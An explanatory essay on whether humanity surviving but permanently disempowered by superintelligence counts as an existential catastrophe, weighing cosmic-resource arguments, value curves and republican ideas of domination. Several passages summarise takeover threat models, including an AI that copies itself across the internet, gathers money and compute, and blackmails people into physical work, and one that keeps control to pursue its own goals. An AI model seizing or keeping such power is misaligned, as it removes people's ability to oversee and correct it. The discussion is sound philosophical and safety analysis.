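# If Humanity Survived but No Longer Mattered: Is Irrelevance to Superintelligence a Catastrophe?

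## What it would mean for humanity to become irrelevant

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Much of the writing about its dangers concerns human extinction, but another possible outcome is that nobody dies and people go on living among machines that run the economy, the state and all activity beyond Earth. Humanity would be irrelevant in the sense that what humans want or do would make almost no difference beyond their own small sphere. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how bad that would be, and some think it need not be bad at all.

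In an ordinary town in such a future, people live to a hundred and fifty in good health, and nobody is poor or expects a war. The town council sets the date of the summer festival and argues about a new swimming pool. Anyone who likes physics can study it, though the machines worked out every result long ago. People vote in elections, but their votes don't affect the rules by which AI systems manage the planet, or the probes those systems send to other stars. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, thinks something like this is a likely result if present AI development soon leads to human-level general AI. Humanity would survive, with no limit on the quality of life that modest resources can buy, but would hold only a tiny part of the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. What have the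 people of this town lost, and does their loss belong in the same class as extinction?

### Where comfortable powerlessness fits among existential catastrophes

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the range of good futures still open to humanity and its descendants. Extinction is the clearest example, but the idea was broader from the start. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". To illustrate the severity he had in mind, he grouped life imprisonment with death. A prisoner may be warm and well fed but have no chance of the sort of life he aspires to.

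Bostrom's early categories of existential risk were bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. A superintelligence that took over and pursued a faulty goal would produce a shriek, a future with advanced capacities that realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. A slow drift towards a world with only a minuscule degree of what people value would be a whimper. The town could be either, depending on its history. But Bostrom admitted that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable.

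Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, offered a tidier scheme built around "technological maturity", the point at which economic productivity and control over nature come close to the feasible maximum. It has four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there.
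- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general, which includes the machines. They have mature technology, so the town's world is not stagnant. It could be a flawed realisation, or a subsequent ruination if people first governed that technology well and later lost control. "Irremediably" means that no one can feasibly fix the flaw, which describes the town well enough. "Dismally" means that only a small part of the attainable value is ever realised, and that depends mostly on what the machines are like. Bostrom's own example of a flawed realisation is a future of machines that produce great wealth but lack consciousness, so nobody enjoys it. Adding a few billion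 contented humans would hardly change the total. If the machines are conscious and lead splendid lives, however, most of the attainable value may be realised, even though the townspeople are just as powerless.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in. Extinction leaves a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia leaves a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The town still has a civilisation, so it could only be a dystopia, though "terrible" seems the wrong word for it. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia defines the term more technically, as a civilisation without most of the value it might have had, and reports that Ord further divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. If the town is a dystopia,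 it is the kind most inhabitants want. Whether it is one depends on the moral theory. For a classical utilitarian, even a world in which everyone permanently lives like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries may qualify, because a world optimised for good experience would contain so much more of it. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering would find little to object to in the privileged world.

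Ord's discussion of AI also leaves open whether the catastrophe is the loss of control itself or the bad future that will probably follow from it. In the chapter reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, he writes that a takeover which left humanity alive "could easily be an existential catastrophe nonetheless", because humanity would have permanently ceded control of the future. A few lines later he allows that, with luck, the result could be "a good or decent outcome".

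*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) comes close to an answer by asking what "potential" could mean. One candidate is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves rejects it with a thought experiment in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and has about a 1% chance of ever falling. The best possible future is as good as before, yet the regime's arrival seems to be just the kind of event that "existential catastrophe" is meant to describe. Another candidate is the expected value if humanity follows the best possible course from now on. That fails too, because people fear permanent dictatorships on the grounds that humanity will probably not follow the best course. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability.

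On that reading, losing control can either reduce or increase humanity's potential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under human control a future worth 100 and a future worth 0 are equally likely, so the expected value is 50. Permanently transferring power to machines that will certainly produce a future worth 5 destroys nine-tenths of humanity's potential. If the machines will certainly produce a future worth 60, the transfer increases that potential, even though humans never again decide anything important. Greaves lists "friendly" advanced AI among possible "existential eucatastrophes", events as good as existential catastrophes are bad. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* similarly counts disempowerment as a catastrophe when it makes the future substantially worse than it would have been under continued human control.

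All of this is compatible with valuing control for its own sake. A person who believes that human self-direction is part of what makes a future good can rate the future worth 60 much lower, and Greaves's definition allows this. But that belief has to come from ethics rather than from a definition. Bostrom, writing about his own term, says it is "on no account a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad".

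### Permanent disempowerment

The term "permanent disempowerment" is more descriptive and avoids some of this. It means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to shape large-scale outcomes or to regain that ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of the ways AI could lead to disaster, gives a two-part test: humanity must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction, and it must permanently lack any realistic means of restoring that influence. Humans may be numerous and prosperous throughout.

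For Sienicki and Sienicki, meaningful influence requires a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. It does not require people to supervise every machine or understand every component. Delegation alone is therefore not disempowerment. A country whose AI systems run the power grid and draft the budget depends on them heavily, but it has not lost its influence if its citizens can still replace them. Conversely, a parliament with full formal authority could go on passing laws long after its votes have stopped affecting anything.

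Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish two quantities. H(t) is the level of effective human influence at time t, on a scale from 0 to 1. Q is the probability that humanity avoids permanent loss of influence, given that some hazardous AI-driven process occurs, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − Q. An H near zero describes a condition that might last a thousand years and still end, and a low Q is a forecast. Neither shows that the loss is permanent, nor does failure to recover by a particular date. To show that, one must explain why humanity will remain unable to recover.

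AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* contrasts an AI takeover with a pandemic or a nuclear war, which ends and leaves survivors able to rebuild. An AI that has taken control for its own long-term purposes would keep control in order to go on pursuing them. This argument is persuasive for a single system with far-reaching goals, or a close alliance of such systems. It is weaker if humans have merely become dependent on a great many machines, none of which is trying to stay in control. In that case, the obstacle to recovery might be lost skill or cost, which people can sometimes overcome.

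The word "realistic" in the test is also rather vague. Sienicki and Sienicki set no threshold, so it is unclear whether a 1% chance of overthrowing the regime in Greaves's example would count as a realistic means of restoration. They accept that calling disempowerment existential involves value judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Their test can establish that the town is permanently disempowered, but not how much that should matter to anyone.

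Humanity could be forced into irrelevance. Ord's chapter sketches an AI that copies itself across the internet, gathers money and computing power, and persuades or blackmails people into doing its physical work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how it could also happen without a revolt, as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, the state and culture. Or people could agree to it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects humans to voluntarily grant AI systems more and more power, even if developers succeed in making each system do what its user wants. Some writers favour deliberately handing ultimate control to AI judged trustworthy. The route surely affects whether anyone has been wronged, but it may matter less to the great-grandchildren of the people involved, who will not have consented in any of these cases.

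### Kinds of power

Whether the people in the town are "disempowered" also depends on which power one has in mind. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, starts from a distinction between power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things. Power-over can be harmless: a good basketball coach directs the players with their consent and to their benefit. Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

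- Domination: someone else holds illegitimate power over people, whether or not they use it.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build flourishing everyday lives, with food, shelter, friendships and meaningful pursuits.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The townspeople are almost completely disenfranchised, though they are not incapacitated. If the machines could interfere with them at will and need not answer to their interests, the townspeople probably also live under domination, even though the machines never interfere.

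These distinctions matter because AI can gain some kinds of power without humans losing any. Domination requires someone to be dominated, but one party's power-to can grow without reducing anyone else's. When a researcher finds a cure for cancer, she grows rich and powerful, and patients can do more than they could before. Growth in what AI can do therefore takes nothing from anyone by itself. Humans lose out if AI systems acquire resources at their expense, or use their new capacities to control people or steer civilisation without them.

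In one of Bales's examples, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems hold the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The AI systems might leave Earth alone out of concern for humans, or because humans had weapons terrible enough to deter conquest. Humanity would govern its own part of the galaxy but have no say in the rest. Bales calls this disenfranchisement, but leaves somewhat open whether it counts as "disempowerment", because he finds it hard to decide whether the word applies without also deciding whether the situation is bad.

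He does say that the answer might depend on whether the AI civilisation is itself morally desirable, and on whether morality is "insatiable", requiring that vast resources go to the moral project wherever they are available. If AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it might be just for them to have most of the influence once they existed, but it would not follow that humans ought to create them.

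### Four losses under one name

"Irrelevance" covers at least four losses: a share of resources, self-government, usefulness to others, and rank or significance. These losses often occur together, but any of them can occur alone. The humans in Bales's divided galaxy, for example, still govern themselves but have plainly lost a share of resources.

A religious order whose members take a vow of poverty gives up its share of resources, but it may still elect its own superiors, nurse the sick and enjoy more respect than it had when it was rich. A falling share also need not mean having less. Someone who goes from owning a tenth of 100 to a hundredth of 10,000 has ten times as much. In a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' work, Matthew Barnett points out that groups commonly lose relative power as economies grow, as the aristocracy did in the industrial revolution, and that people do not generally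 think this was bad.

People can lose self-government and keep everything else. A rich and popular singer under a court-ordered conservatorship may keep her fortune, audience and fame while somebody else makes every large decision in her life. Monarchs who became figureheads also mostly kept their formal position. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, asks how they went from absolute power to having very little freedom to act.

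A craftsman loses only his usefulness when a machine takes over his trade and he retires on a full pension. Nobody needs his skill any more, but he keeps his money, his vote and his neighbours' regard. The best human Go players lost only their rank. After computers overtook them, the reigning world champion, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Professionals still compete for prizes and draw audiences.

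The same separations appear in imagined futures with superintelligence. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Under the "benevolent dictator", people no longer govern themselves, but everybody knows that an AI runs society by strict rules, and most approve. Under the "protector god", people have also lost self-government, but asking them would not reveal it, because the AI intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of control and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

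In the "enslaved god" scenario, humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce unimaginable technology and wealth. Humans keep control and resources, though perhaps only a few people hold them. But humans are no longer the most intelligent beings, and if the machine can do all the work better and more cheaply, nobody needs human labor. Humans can therefore lose their usefulness and intellectual rank even while they stay in charge. Anyone who finds those losses intolerable has a reason not to build superintelligence, whoever controls it. Someone who cares only about resources or self-government could accept it, provided that human property and institutions lasted.

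## The case that losing most of the future's resources is a catastrophe

A smaller share of resources looks like the mildest of these losses, since a billionaire can lose nine-tenths of her fortune and live much as before. But the most sweeping argument that the comfortable town is a catastrophe concerns resources and almost nothing else. It has four steps:

1. The part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach is vast.
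2. Such a civilisation could turn that matter and energy into things of value, above all into good lives.
3. Whoever controls the matter and energy decides what becomes of it.
4. A humanity that permanently holds only a tiny allotment therefore forfeits almost everything it could have achieved.

The conclusion also depends on an often unstated assumption that whoever controls the rest of the resources won't do anything comparably good with them. Most of what follows assumes that the machines fill the other galaxies with something worthless, such as factories that build more factories, and leaves aside whether AI could create the value instead.

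### How much is out there

The figure of about 4 billion reachable galaxies in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), an engineering study of how a civilisation might colonise the universe. They imagine dismantling Mercury over about three decades to build a swarm of solar collectors, then launching self-replicating probes at every galaxy within range. If each replicator weighs 30 grams, the launches need at most about six hours of the swarm's power. Slower probes reach fewer galaxies, because the expansion of space carries distant ones out of range before the probes arrive. At 99% of the speed of light the probes reach about 4.1 billion galaxies, at 80% about 760 million, and at 50% about 120 million.

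Other estimates are higher, such as the 20 billion used in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill. Alien civilisations may reach some of these galaxies first, though Nesov expects that a nontrivial portion would still be available to humanity. A small allotment would still be small after any of these corrections. Even if probes could travel at only half the speed of light, one galaxy would be less than a hundred-millionth of the total.

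Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people all this matter could support. The estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way, which Bostrom took to contain about 10^13 stars. If 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. It could hold far more if minds can run on computers. A star's energy might power 10^42 operations per second and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so one star could run 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38. If each life lasts a century, every second the supercluster stays empty means the loss of more than 10^13 possible lives on the biological estimate and about 10^29 on the computational one.

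Readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person can use the lower number, which is still about ten trillion times the population of one crowded planet. The argument doesn't require utilitarianism either. Bostrom allows that value may lie in flourishing, meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty. He assumes only that a person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other happy people exist or because they live far in the future.

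Some people will still reject the second step. Forethought acknowledges that, from certain environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, settling other star systems might itself be a moral catastrophe, and it is best to leave most of the cosmos alone. Someone who thinks this may be appalled by the machines' factories, but won't regret that human cities weren't built there instead.

The third step is easier to defend. *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the main reason to expect any particular feature of life in the distant future is that something "actively wants it to be there". Humans would presumably choose a future with consciousness in it and people who care about one another. A machine with no preference for such things has no reason to supply them. Early control matters most because, in Forethought's view, the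 first periods of settlement will capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, so humans who missed out then could not count on another chance.

### From delay to disempowerment

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" is about the starlight that falls on empty space while people delay developing the technology to use it. He concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades' delay loses a tiny fraction of the total, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom never limited existential catastrophe to extinction, so the category also includes a future in which humanity survives with a single star. According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase today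 usually mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, not the loss from delay.

Nesov applies similar reasoning to the decision to build AGI, meaning AI that can go on developing technology without human help. Nesov compares the small share of the universe that AGIs might give humanity within ten years with what humanity could get by waiting, perhaps for as little as 1,000 years, before starting an intelligence explosion. By Bostrom's estimate of how much delay a reduction in risk is worth, waiting 1,000 years is worthwhile if it raises the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe by one in a million.

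Something else might destroy humanity during a long pause on AI. Nesov replies that humans create almost all the existential risks on such timescales, and that a world able to enforce a lasting pause on AI could probably handle the others too. That inference seems hasty, because a ban on engineered pandemics has to cover a great many laboratories, while a ban on training large AI systems can focus on a limited number of data centres.

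### A ceiling on individual growth

Nesov's most distinctive point is that losing billions of galaxies would limit how far any individual in the town could grow. A given amount of matter can do only so much computation, and only so much matter fits around one star. A mind spread over several stars would have to wait years for signals to pass between its parts. The townspeople might improve their memories, live for thousands of years and later give up their biological bodies. But anyone who kept growing would eventually reach the limit of humanity's allotment, far below the level of the ruling minds.

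Nesov distinguishes the resource cap from the other things one might fear in such a future because matter is scarce even for a superintelligence. Once it has set aside some matter for humans, a superintelligence could easily provide excellent medicine or an interesting life. The cap also matters more over time. Long after the stars have burned out, protons may decay and black holes will evaporate, and a civilisation with a small stock of matter will have to accept shorter lives, smaller minds or its own end.

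How troubling this is depends on how high the ceiling is, and it may be very high. On Bostrom's estimates, one star shared among 10 billion people would give each of them the computing power of 10^15 human brains. If humanity got only the sunlight that falls on Earth, which is less than a billionth of the sun's output, each person would still have the computing power of several hundred thousand brains. Only people with unusual ambitions would find that limiting, though some might well develop such ambitions over millions of years.

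### Carlsmith's premise

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the badness of disempowerment an explicit premise. Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave each of six claims about the period up to 2070 a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- People will be able to build AI systems with advanced capabilities, the ability to plan, and an understanding of how power works (65%).
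- They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to use anyway (40%).
- Some systems will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
- This will grow into the permanent disempowerment of almost all of humanity (40%).
- That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

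The product is about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) still presents this argument, including the catastrophe premise, as a leading formulation.

Carlsmith wrote of that premise, "I haven't thought about this one very much". His 95% also covers every way in which AI systems might permanently disempower almost everyone against their will, and he lists killing them as one of those ways. A person could accept that figure and still give a much lower one for comfortable survival like the town's.

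Carlsmith grants that disempowerment would be much less bad if the AI systems that took over were conscious and happy, or shared some human values. He also doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to power over AI. He thinks that sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, but that humanity should choose this deliberately and with full knowledge, and isn't yet mature enough to choose well.

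The premise has little effect on Carlsmith's 5% total, which falls to just under 3% if the premise is cut from 95% to 50%. But it greatly affects how we should regard a future in which people survive, and for that case Carlsmith presumes more than he argues.

### One galaxy for certain, or a coin flip for everything

The case still needs an argument about how value grows with resources. Suppose humanity can either have one galaxy forever, with good lives guaranteed, or take a 50% chance of getting the whole reachable universe and using it well, and otherwise go extinct. With 4 billion galaxies of about 10^11 stars each, the reachable universe has about 4 × 10^20 stars, so one galaxy is 2.5 × 10^-10 of the whole and one star is 2.5 × 10^-21.

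Let n be the number of stars that humanity holds, and set the value of extinction at 0 and of the whole endowment at 1. Here are three ways to fill in the numbers between:

- Linear value is n divided by 4 × 10^20, so every star adds as much as the one before.
- Logarithmic value is ln(1 + n) divided by ln(1 + 4 × 10^20), so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount.
- Saturating value reaches 1 at a single solar system and never rises again.

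| Outcome | Linear | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between everything and extinction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One galaxy for certain | 2.5 × 10^-10 | 0.53 | 1 |
| One star for certain | 2.5 × 10^-21 | 0.015 | 1 |

Someone who values resources linearly should toss the coin. She should give up the galaxy for any chance better than one in 4 billion of winning everything. To her, the thriving town and a lifeless Earth are nearly the same outcome, because both fall so far short of what was possible.

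Someone who thinks value levels off as resources grow should refuse the coin toss and every gamble like it. He would also think that a town with one solar system has lost nothing.

If value is logarithmic in the number of stars, keeping the galaxy is narrowly better than gambling it. The break-even point is the square root of the total number of stars, or 2 × 10^10 stars, which is a fifth of a galaxy. A person with this value function who held only one star should gamble it on a 2% chance of getting all the stars.

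The 0.53 is weak evidence, however, because it depends on counting in stars. If we count in galaxies instead, the sure galaxy is worth ln(2) divided by ln(1 + 4 × 10^9), or about 0.03, and the coin flip is much better. Choosing a unit means choosing the scale at which extra resources start to matter less, and using a logarithm doesn't tell us which scale is right.

Much of the disagreement about irrelevance is over these curves. Two people who agree on every fact about the town and the machines can still disagree about whether the outcome is a triumph or nearly as bad as extinction.

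### Which curve?

Linear value is attractive because it counts everyone's life equally. A happy life near a distant star seems just as worth having even if there is already one on Earth. But linear value also implies that we should take appalling gambles. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to live almost as they like, on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is vastly better than a guarantee of that utopia. Most people would think it mad to take this bet on humanity's behalf, which is one reason to suppose that value has an upper limit.

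But it is hard to specify what the limit applies to. Suppose it applies to the value of the universe as a whole. The universe is probably so big, and has so many other civilisations, that anything Earth's civilisation does moves the total only a short way along the curve. A short enough piece of a curve is almost straight, so value is again effectively linear. The saturating column is right only if the limit applies to the difference that Earth's civilisation makes, whatever exists elsewhere.

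To account for bad things as well as good ones, Moorhouse and MacAskill first consider adding up goods and bads separately, with a limit on each. If one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the limit on goods, then by symmetry one miserable solar system gets more than halfway to the limit on bads. A civilisation of 10^22 stars could therefore lose more than half its value because of what happened around one of them. Anyone who accepts this view should worry much less about how many galaxies humans own than about whether anything suffers in the galaxies machines own.

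The alternative is to subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit. On this view, if happiness and misery exactly cancelled across millions of galaxies, the whole would be no better than extinction. Adding one happy solar system would then turn it into a mostly great future, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow and not very plausible set of views treat a small future as good enough. These are real problems, but the linear view has the problem of the mad gamble, and it isn't obvious which is worse.

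Many people will want to combine the two views. Bostrom considers the idea that some goods, such as diversity, run out, and replies that his conclusion survives if at least some significant component of value keeps growing. That is right only if the growing component is large enough. Suppose half the value of the whole endowment comes from goods that one solar system can supply, perhaps knowledge and the survival of human cultures, and the other half grows linearly with resources. A sure galaxy is then worth slightly more than 0.5, and the coin flip is worth 0.5. Losing the rest of the universe would forfeit just under half of all possible value, which is an enormous loss but does not quite destroy *most* of humanity's potential.

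Suppose instead that we set the weights by looking at a single star, and say that the linear goods make up just 1% of the value around it. Across 4 × 10^20 stars, they add up to 4 × 10^18 times the value of everything around the first star, and the other goods become negligible. So a person who cares "a little" about scale has to say whether the linear goods are a small part of the value one solar system offers or of the value the universe offers, because the two answers lead to opposite conclusions about the town.

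Forethought has the same difficulty weighing rival moral theories. In one example, a person gives equal credence to three views. On one, which is unbounded, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 as much as the best feasible future. On the other two, which are bounded, it is worth 0.8 as much. The average is 0.53, so a guaranteed utopia is slightly better than a 50/50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. But this average assumes that the difference between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views.

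Around the 1920s, astronomers began to find that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the simple average, anyone who heard this should have cut the weight they gave the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been, even though they had learned nothing about ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the better methods give the unbounded view more influence than the simple average does. They don't draw strong conclusions, because plausible methods still give different answers about which gambles are worth taking.

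### Who is harmed?

All of this depends on counting missing lives as a loss. A couple who decide against a third child have harmed nobody, however happy the child would have been. Likewise, the 10^38 people who never live in the Virgo Supercluster aren't deprived of anything, because they never exist. The people in the town have very good lives, so it is unclear who has been harmed.

Bostrom points out that the town's later generations aren't victims, even though they hold one star when humanity might have held billions. Any action with a large effect on the future also changes who is born, if only because different sperm fertilise different eggs. If humans had kept control, a woman born in the town in the year 3000 would never have existed, so she can't say that she would have been better off.

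Bostrom also considers the view of a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who cares only about making actual people better or worse off. Sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote. He calls this a large disaster, but one comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. Comfortable disempowerment would take no years from anyone and might add some, so by this measure the town doesn't look like a catastrophe.

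Bostrom answers that some people alive today might survive long enough to share in the cosmic endowment, since advanced technology could halt ageing. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. If more resources keep bringing greater mental powers and longer lives without sharply diminishing returns, even a 1% chance is worth an astronomical amount to each person. Nesov's ceiling would then harm identifiable people. If the reachable universe were divided equally among 10 billion people, each would get 40 billion stars, whereas in the town they all share one star.

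This reply depends heavily on returns not diminishing. Bostrom himself observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of much more modest means. He says it is by no means clear that the benefits of longer life and greater mental powers must diminish in the same way, which is fair, but it is no clearer that they don't. Someone who already has the computing power of 10^15 brains would have to care a great deal about getting more before going without it would be a catastrophe for her.

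Counting only existing people also changes what one should do about AI. Everyone alive today would die during Nesov's thousand-year wait, so a person-affecting utilitarian has a strong reason to want advanced technology soon, and might knowingly accept a small share of the universe in exchange. Nesov objects that if people really put their own survival first, more of them would sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. But people may have other reasons for declining. One commenter on his post doubted that a restored brain would continue the same first-person experience, or that the storage would keep running through a period of upheaval.

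A more radical reply is that a loss doesn't need a victim. Suppose one policy leads after five centuries to a flourishing society, and another leads to a wretched one whose members find life just worth living. The two societies contain entirely different people. The second policy makes nobody in the wretched society worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Almost everyone still thinks the first policy is better, so an outcome can apparently be worse without being worse for anybody.

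That example supports less than the astronomical-waste argument needs, though. It suggests that an outcome is worse if the people who exist have poorer lives than others might have had in their place, but it doesn't show that an outcome is worse if fewer people exist. Someone who accepts the first claim but rejects the second will care about Nesov's ceiling, since the townspeople's lives may be much poorer than those of the larger minds who might have lived, but she won't be troubled by the trillions of empty solar systems.

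The objection also applies to extinction. If people who never come to exist don't count, then the painless extinction of humanity is bad only because of what it does to those alive at the time and to the projects of those who came before. Some philosophers accept this. Others find it a good reason to think that people who never come to exist do count, and they will have trouble explaining why that wouldn't include the people who could have lived in other galaxies.

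### If humans would waste most of it anyway

The coin flip compared the sliver with a universe used well, but humans in control might not use it well. This is the main theme of Forethought's work. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) counts permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a near-total loss of value, so humanity "survives" only if it avoids both. MacAskill argues that survival is the smaller part of the problem. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk gains 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible gains 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

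The 10% is low because a single mistake could spoil an otherwise very good future. People might mistreat digital minds, for instance, or fill the galaxies with blissful machines when friendship and achievement were what mattered. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but their expected product is only about 0.03. A critical review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, objects that the model leaves out futures with negative value, because its factors can't be negative.

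If this is right, losing control is a much smaller loss than the comparison with the best future implied. Humanity would lose an expected value of 0.1 instead of 1, or less if human rule carries a serious risk of something terrible. For anyone who values resources linearly, humanity would still lose nearly all of that value. Falling from 0.1 to the 2.5 × 10^-10 of a single galaxy would leave one part in 400 million of it. Scale is one of the factors in such a product, so a tiny allotment keeps the product near zero however wisely the townspeople use it.

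Human failings weaken the case more if the machines do something more valuable with the other galaxies than build factories. If we expect human control of those galaxies to achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future, machine control that achieved 5% would halve the expected value, and machine control that achieved 10% would lose nothing. The lower one's opinion of human government, the more the case depends on the assumption that the machines produce nothing worthwhile.

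One reason to resist that slide is that people can aim. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses this comparison to argue that a mostly great future isn't necessarily very unlikely just because the target is narrow. According to the paper, the most likely route is for some people to reach roughly the right moral views and then trade or compromise with everybody else. This works only if people still have resources to direct and something to bargain with. The townspeople may reach the right moral views too, but they can act on them only around their own star.

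These fractions can also make a good future sound bad. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns of a "missing mood", because a future worth 10^-5 of the best sounds barren or hollow, although our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be worth no more than that. The town may still be the best place anyone has ever lived, even though on the linear view it is worth 2.5 × 10^-21 of what humanity could have had.

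## The case that being ruled is wrong even when the ruler is kind

Suppose the machines put the other galaxies to excellent use, and the townspeople are content with one star. The argument from resources then gives little ground for complaint. Some philosophers would still say that something is wrong in the town because its people live under a master, even if the master has never done anything bad.

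### The kindly master

The best-known version of this complaint comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an idea of freedom that he traces back to ancient Rome. Philosophers call it republican, in a sense unrelated to any modern party. Suppose a slave has a gentle master who never gives an unwelcome order and lets him spend his days as he likes. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, this slave is free. Pettit thinks he plainly isn't, because the master could sell him or whip him tomorrow, and only the master's goodwill prevents it. Pettit calls living under such a power domination.

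In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit illustrates the idea with the American colonists. Britain might be well disposed towards them, but "the subjects of a kindly master were subjects still". Even if the British government took only a penny from them in tax, its power to do so also let it take their last penny.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), an article applying republican ideas to AI, quotes Pettit's definition of domination: one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Domination therefore comes in degrees and may cover only some of a person's choices. For example, an employer may dominate a waitress during her shift but have no power over whom she marries.

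Interference doesn't always involve domination. Pettit's example is an alcoholic whose friend locks up the drinks cupboard. If the alcoholic asked for this and can have the key back at a day's notice, the friend is only carrying out his decision. Pettit thinks a state can likewise tax and restrict people without dominating them, as long as something forces it to serve interests that its citizens share and would readily acknowledge.

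Pettit argues that power over others is bad even when nobody uses it, partly because of how people live under it. They watch the powerful person's moods, flatter him, and avoid anything he might dislike. A free person can look others in the eye without fear or deference.

### From a master to a machine

Pettit's definition of domination fits the town. The AI systems that run the planet could cancel the summer festival or close the physics library, so they have the capacity to interfere. They could do so with impunity, because no court could punish them and no election could remove them. The townspeople now make these choices themselves. A benevolent superintelligence therefore dominates them, and more thoroughly than any slave owner could, because no slave owner had the means to control everything.

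Republican theorists have a standard list of remedies for governments that are too powerful, and some would work well on a machine. A superintelligence could obey a written constitution and apply general, public laws more consistently than any judge. Several AI systems could keep one another in check. But Pettit's list ends with active citizens who watch the government and challenge its abuses, and he says the whole system inevitably relies on them.

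Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines what happens when citizens can no longer do this. He imagines a superintelligence with a strictly limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep authority over everything else. They can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and they must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, but he concludes that it would still dominate people.

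He contrasts a superintelligence with a central bank. Central bankers may explain their decisions badly, but legislators and their staff economists can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Every check on a superintelligence, however, depends on people's ability to judge its work for themselves, so if they lose that ability, all the checks weaken together.

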